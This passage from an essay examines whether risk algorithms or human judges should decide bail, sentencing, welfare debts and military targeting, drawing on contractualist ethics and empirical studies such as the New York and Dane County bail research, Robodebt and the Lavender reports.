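The condition about control reduces accuracy. Jorgensen reports that a simple predictor using only birthdate and number of previous convictions did better than COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case, which can draw on up to 137 features. Nobody can control their birthdate, so her conditions would exclude one of that predictor's two inputs. But there may not be much accuracy to lose. She cites a 2016 audit by Julia Angwin and colleagues, which found that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS classed as highly likely to be rearrested for a violent crime actually were, a result no better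 than that of the judges in the invented city.

Jorgensen's conditions also count against much of what human judges do. In the United States, a defendant can often avoid detention by paying a deposit, typically $10,000, which he gets back if he appears in court. People who stay in jail because they can't pay have a median income of $15,109 a year. Jorgensen thinks detaining them violates their right to be treated as individuals, however carefully the judge considers each case.

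### Before and after anyone knows the names

Of the 9,000 harmless people the police arrest, the judges detain 1,600 and the machine detains 1,400, so a harmless person's chance of detention falls from 17.8 to 15.6 per cent. Suppose 900 people are in both groups. Then the machine releases 700 harmless people the judges would have detained and detains 500 the judges would have released, including the man who met the councillor.

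Enoch and colleagues imagine parents choosing a criminal justice system for their children. The parents would surely prefer a system that was less likely to convict an innocent person to one that based its verdicts on better kinds of evidence. By the same reasoning, a parent whose harmless child might one day be arrested should choose the machine. This is a good reason to prefer the machine, but it does not yet give the man in jail an answer.

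Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), partly to explain why small benefits to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a serious harm to one. Contractualists compare each person's complaint with the complaints of other individuals. When the harm is only a risk, they disagree about which complaint to compare. The ex ante version uses the complaint each person has before anyone knows who will suffer, so an unlikely harm counts for less. The ex post version uses the complaint of the person who actually suffers, and doesn't discount it because the harm was unlikely. Scanlon took the ex post view in his book but later moved towards the ex ante view.

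Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of none. Frick thinks we may choose the second because it gives every child better prospects, even though about a thousand will die. It would be different if doctors already knew which thousand children carried a gene that would make the vaccine fail, because we could not tell those children that the choice was in their interests.

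On the ex ante view, the city can truthfully tell the man that the machine lowered his chance of detention only if he knew nothing about himself that affected his score. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless people are young men from one heavily policed district. The judges detain 22 per cent of them and the machine 35 per cent, while the rate for the other 8,000 falls from about 17 to 13 per cent. In total, the judges still detain 1,600 harmless people and the machine 1,400. If the man is from that district, the machine made his prospects worse, and the city could have known this in advance. He is then more like a child with the gene, or like the minority in Simpson and Müller's table. A risk score works by finding features that separate people, so groups like this are likely to exist, and the city should look for them before it tells anyone that the machine improved his prospects.

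The ex post view counts his four months in jail in full. But each of the 700 people the machine spared would have had the same complaint against the judges, and Scanlon allowed the number of people affected to break a tie between equally serious complaints. So using the machine instead of the judges may still be justified. The ex post view is harder to apply to the question of whether to detain anyone at all. If a stabbing is worse for its victim than four months in jail is for a detainee, comparing complaints one by one seems to favour jailing all 10,000 people to prevent a single stabbing. A contractualist can avoid this by giving extra weight to harm the state itself inflicts, but must then say how much.

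Frick also requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable to the people it affects, given what is known by then. Suppose a government draws lots to choose a few people for lethal medical experiments, and the resulting cures give everyone a better chance of a long life. The policy is in everyone's interests before the draw, but when the doctors come for the people chosen, they can't truthfully tell those people that it is in their interests. Similarly, when the city puts the man in a cell, it knows who he is and that detention will make him worse off. His earlier prospects no longer help to justify detaining him, and the same would be true if a judge had detained him.

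The fall from 17.8 to 15.6 per cent can give an arrestee a reason to prefer the machine to the judges, but it can't justify detaining him. For that, the councillor has to appeal to the potential victims. If the city released everyone it couldn't distinguish from him, 30 in every 100 would hurt somebody, and those victims could reasonably object. This is the best answer she can give him, and its strength depends on how badly the victims would be hurt. It also means he is detained for other people's safety, so the city should compensate him. It can't pay only the 1,400, because it will never know who they are, but it could pay every detainee who isn't later convicted. Germany compensates people it detains and then acquits, and in 2020 it raised the payment to 75 euros a day, or about 9,000 euros for four months.

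## What human deliberation adds in practice

A real councillor couldn't give a detainee the figures that the councillor in the invented city gives, because nobody finds out what a jailed person would have done if free. Yet defenders of automated force rely on the claim that machines decide better, and many critics assume that a person involved in the decision actually deliberates. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly in courts, and found that neither is true everywhere.

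### What jailed defendants would have done

Computer scientists call the councillor's difficulty the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that a program learns to predict, such as whether a defendant came back to court, and it exists only for defendants whom judges released. Suppose judges jail most men who turn up drunk to their hearings. The court's records then show mainly how sober men behave after release. A program trained on those records, which don't include drunkenness, might rate a drunk man as safe to release, and nobody would notice the mistake as long as judges kept jailing men like him.

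Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around part of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a program on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which involved a decision to jail or release someone. Cases there are assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers could therefore take the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and check which of them the program would have jailed.

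For example, suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and 150 of the 900 miss a court date. Strict judges release 800 of every 1,000, and 120 of those miss one. The program picks out the 100 people it rates as riskiest among the lenient judges' 900, and 50 of them missed court. Jailing those 100 would have left 800 people free and 100 missed dates, 20 fewer than the strict judges had with the same number released. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. But the method can only identify more people the lenient judges should have jailed, not which of the people they did jail were safe to release.

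The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the program chose among all the defendants. It cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only that risk. The real judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those then missed court. The simulation had to assume that people the judges jailed would have behaved like released people with similar records, and no court put the program in charge.

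Some apparent mistakes may also be deliberate, if a judge cares about something the program doesn't predict. Ashesh Rambachan tried to allow for this by counting only decisions that no consistent set of aims could explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges, though not necessarily all, make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

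### Judges who overrule a score

Most courts that use risk scores leave the final decision to a judge, so the practical question is whether her changes improve on the score. In the invented city, 70 of every 100 people the machine detains are harmless. A judge who frees 100 of them at random will free about 70 harmless people and 30 future offenders. A judge's deliberation makes the decisions more accurate only if she chooses whom to free better than random selection would.

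Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied a similar test to bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the people each judge released with those an algorithm would have released at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look bad for being lenient. Because misconduct can be observed only among people who are released, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They measured how misconduct changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then extended the trend to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given risk score were released.

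On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random choice. The remaining 10 per cent did better and were also fairer. The version of the study by Angelova and colleagues on the *Review of Economic Studies* website gives the same split. The results come from one city and depend on extending the trend correctly. They were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes.

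The good judges used the facts available to the algorithm much as the weaker judges did, but they seem to have been better at using facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A city could identify the good judges by checking their past decisions, but it would then have to decide whether the other 90 per cent should keep the power to overrule the algorithm.

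That study suits the argument for machines because the law there let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have more to consider. In the early 2000s, Virginia started giving its judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and received sentences about 23 per cent shorter. So judges paid attention to the scores, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison got one.

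To measure the policy's overall effect, the researchers compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total imprisonment didn't fall, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

Age helps to explain this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only four. Someone who measures only reoffending will call that difference a failure of human judgement, while someone who thinks a sentence should reflect blame may think deliberation served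 its purpose. Less admirably, the judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

### Two trials in real courts

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on a person's age, charge and criminal record. The court commissioner received the score in half of first court hearings and decided without it in the other half. The commissioner could release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail, which not everybody can pay.

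*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that showing commissioners risk scores changed their decisions modestly but had no detectable effect on results. When a defendant scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, commissioners released him on a signature in 45 per cent of cases if they saw the score and 58 per cent if they didn't. In the group with scores, 28 per cent of defendants were involved in new criminal activity, against 27 per cent in the other group, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

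Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The score may not have sorted people well, since defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, because it seemed able to deter only about 5 per cent of people. If so, even a perfect predictor could have achieved very little through bail decisions. Locking people up has a more direct effect, but the bail example still suggests that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better results.

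In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial to estimate what would have happened without the human. The trial never let the score decide, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits. Both the score alone and Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioners did. The human decisions were better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who then gets arrested again. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the score wasn't clearly better at any ratio they tested.

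This finding and the study of bail judges measure different things, so both can be true even though they seem to conflict. In cases where commissioners didn't see the score, they required cash bail 25.2 per cent of the time, while the score would have recommended it in 36.5 per cent of the same cases (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, longer version). A stricter rule usually imposes bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks people equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate fixed. A city that buys a machine gets its cut-off as well as its predictions, and a badly chosen cut-off can lead to poor decisions even when the predictions are accurate.

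In Utah, judges were often harsher than the assessment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial of the same assessment with 9,855 cases. In 52.7 per cent of the cases without a score, the judge required cash although the assessment would have recommended release without it. With the score, that fell to 46.1 per cent. Utah judges made this first decision from paper files, with no hearing and nobody speaking for the defendant, so they could add their own judgement but hardly any information that a machine couldn't also have read.

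Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores for predicting only what happens if the court does nothing. Suppose two men have the same score because each has a 30 per cent risk of rearrest if released without bail. Bail would reduce one man's risk to 10 per cent, but it would make the other lose his job and raise his risk to 40 per cent. They propose a method that considers what would happen both with and without bail, and show that how judges and scores compare varies substantially with how bad one thinks cash bail is and how much one regrets imposing it needlessly.

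Studies so far give little reason for enthusiasm about pairing judges with AI. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decision-making, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to advice.

### People who trust the machine too much

Judges in these studies often ignored the machine. In other settings people rely on machines too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 1999 with students who watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it noticed the event only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid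 also followed many of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

Training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. All of them could see the mammograms, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree.

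Adding a person to a good machine doesn't usually improve the results. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the machine, and to hurt when the machine was better. A person checking a machine that outperforms people will therefore often remove some of the benefit of using it.

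Incentives also affect whether people follow a machine. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows one is blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so voters' attention made judges more likely to follow the advice without noticeably improving their decisions.

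In 2022, Ben Green used evidence of this kind to criticize laws that require human oversight. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that most people can't do the oversight the policies require. He thought the policies also did harm, because they gave governments an excuse to adopt faulty systems and let the blame fall on the human supervisors. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before anyone approves the system.

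Green is right to ask for evidence that human oversight works, but there is evidence that it sometimes does. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. Like the good bail judges, they had information the software lacked, in this case details from the call.

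### Twenty seconds to approve a target

The most detailed public account of AI-assisted targeting comes from Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the army used a system called Lavender early in the war in Gaza, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time.

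The army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with the law. The officers were anonymous, and no outside investigator has published the system's records, so nobody can tell from public evidence how typical the 20 seconds were. The two accounts are partly compatible, because analysts can be required to examine each target independently but work at a pace that leaves no time for it.

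American figures are less specific. An operator who approved 80 targets an hour with Project Maven would have 45 seconds for each. In 2024, the researcher Emelia Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted a targeting cell to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, and that a cell with Maven had about 20 people. If those 20 people each worked alone without a break, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Some of the decisions would be to reject a target. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg the same year that a human checks every step involving AI.

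An officer with 20 seconds to review a target may still have the power to refuse, which is one part of deliberation. In that time he can also reject a woman whom the system has mistaken for a male militant. But if he checks only the target's sex, he can't catch other mistakes, because he considers no evidence that a man on the list is a shopkeeper rather than a militant. Suppose 10 of every 100 names are wrong, and nine of those ten are men. His check removes the one woman and leaves nine mistakes in a list of 99.

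A defender could reply that experts often judge well in seconds. A chess master sees a good move at once, and a nurse may realise a baby is ill before she can say why. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed that to trust it, an expert needs a setting with regular patterns and enough practice with feedback to learn them. The nurse finds out which babies were ill, but an officer who approves a strike on a house at night may never learn who was in it, so thousands of approvals might not improve his judgement.

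Humans, like machines, can approve decisions quickly and without much deliberation. In 2018, a US appeals court described bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, as often lasting seconds and rarely more than a few minutes.

Lack of time is also partly a choice. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. That is a large team for an army in a hurry, but a possible one. Unlike the guard at the gate, an army working through a list of names can usually assign more reviewers or attack fewer people.

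### The debts nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of what can go wrong when an institution removes people from a decision. It used coercion rather than force, since it demanded money and didn't lock anyone up. The software was very simple, so the failure can't be blamed on opacity.

The welfare agency wanted to recover money from people who had claimed benefits while earning more than they reported. Claimants reported their income each fortnight, and the tax office supplied their income for the whole year. From 2016, an automated system compared the two, and if a claimant didn't explain a difference, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate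 that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income, and demand her benefits back.

Officers had sometimes used averages before, but they normally investigated a discrepancy first, for example by asking employers for pay records. The new system left claimants to find old payslips and disprove the debt themselves. The agency went from investigating about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016.

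The law didn't allow the government to establish a debt by averaging alone, as the government conceded in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid some A$751 million. A royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands, and in 2023 it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

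An officer who had to phone the student's employer would have learned that the student had no job for half the year. The officer might not have known that the rule was unlawful, but would have seen that it gave the wrong answer, and so would colleagues in thousands of other cases. Because nobody looked at individual files before the letters went out, the complaints came from claimants, whom the department could treat as debtors.

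Yet government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the scheme continued for more than two years. Careful deliberation about a few cases helped those claimants, but it couldn't help anyone else while the department refused to apply its conclusions to other debts. The case therefore supports Huq's preference for correcting the system, but it also shows that individual appeals can reveal that the system is wrong.

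### What makes a review useful

A reviewer needs enough time to form her own view. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people relied less on an AI system's wrong advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it, or had to wait for it. Participants liked these versions of the system least, which suggests that a busy office would soon drop them. A bail judge could write down whether she would release a man before she sees his risk score. The court would then have a record of how often the score changed her mind, and whether the score was right.

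Time to deliberate is of little use without independent information. Such information isn't always enough, since the radiologists had the image and still followed wrong advice. But the good bail judges and the hotline staff suggest that it can help a lot. A judge who reads only the machine's summary can't check its facts. If she can question the defendant, phone his employer or see the original police report, she can find out that the missed court date on his record was his brother's. For a strike, the equivalent would be a second source that the first analyst hasn't already fed into the system.

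The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being penalized. A judge may have the legal power to overrule a machine that recommends detention, but she has a strong reason not to if she expects a newspaper to blame her for every release. An analyst whose commander counts approved targets has a similar reason not to reject one. Reviewers who are free to refuse can still do so unwisely, as most of the bail judges in the override study did. An institution might therefore let everyone pause a decision but let only people with good records reverse it.

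Reviewers get better only if they learn how their cases turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) stresses that people who hear the correct answer after each case can learn how accurate they and the machine are, and how to combine the two judgments. Courts rarely provide this feedback. They could tell a judge each month which of the people she released returned to court, but not whether the people she jailed would have returned, a gap known as the selective labels problem. Someone must also have the power to change the rule when the same mistake keeps appearing, and no one in Robodebt did.

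An institution can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports already do something similar when they insert pictures of guns into X-ray images of luggage. A court could add 20 invented files with wrong scores to a training day, and an army could add 20 wrong names to an exercise. If the reviewers caught only two of the 20, the institution would know that its human check was mostly a formality.

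### Nobody has measured the best way to kill

None of the court studies put a machine in sole charge of real defendants, so their figures for machines are estimates of what would have happened. The studies count missed court dates and arrests, but mostly leave out how jail affected the people held there. Arrest counts also depend partly on where the police patrol. Finally, the studies record what judges decided but not how they reached their decisions, so when a judge did better than the algorithm, the data can't show whether the reason was careful deliberation or good instinct.

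There is much less evidence on lethal force. Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of machines with soldiers in 2022, and none has been made public since. The record of how humans perform is also unreliable. In 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for the *New York Times Magazine*. They found that about one in five of the coalition's strikes, which people had planned and approved, had killed a civilian, a rate more than 31 times as high as the coalition acknowledged.

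Labels are also a worse problem in war than in court. A court can see whether a released defendant comes back, but an army usually decides for itself whether a man it killed was a fighter. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that, according to several officials, the US government counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Records like that would label nearly every man a program helped to kill as a legitimate target, so a program trained and tested on them would appear highly accurate.

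Even if the 90 per cent figure were accurate, it would measure only how well the system sorts names, and would leave out the neighbours who die when a bomb hits a house. An army that claims its weapon produces the best outcome would have to say which deaths it counted and what it compared them with. Critics who want a human to approve each strike also lack figures, because no published experiment shows how many wrong targets an officer with ten minutes and a second source would reject, compared with one who has 20 seconds and a name on a screen.
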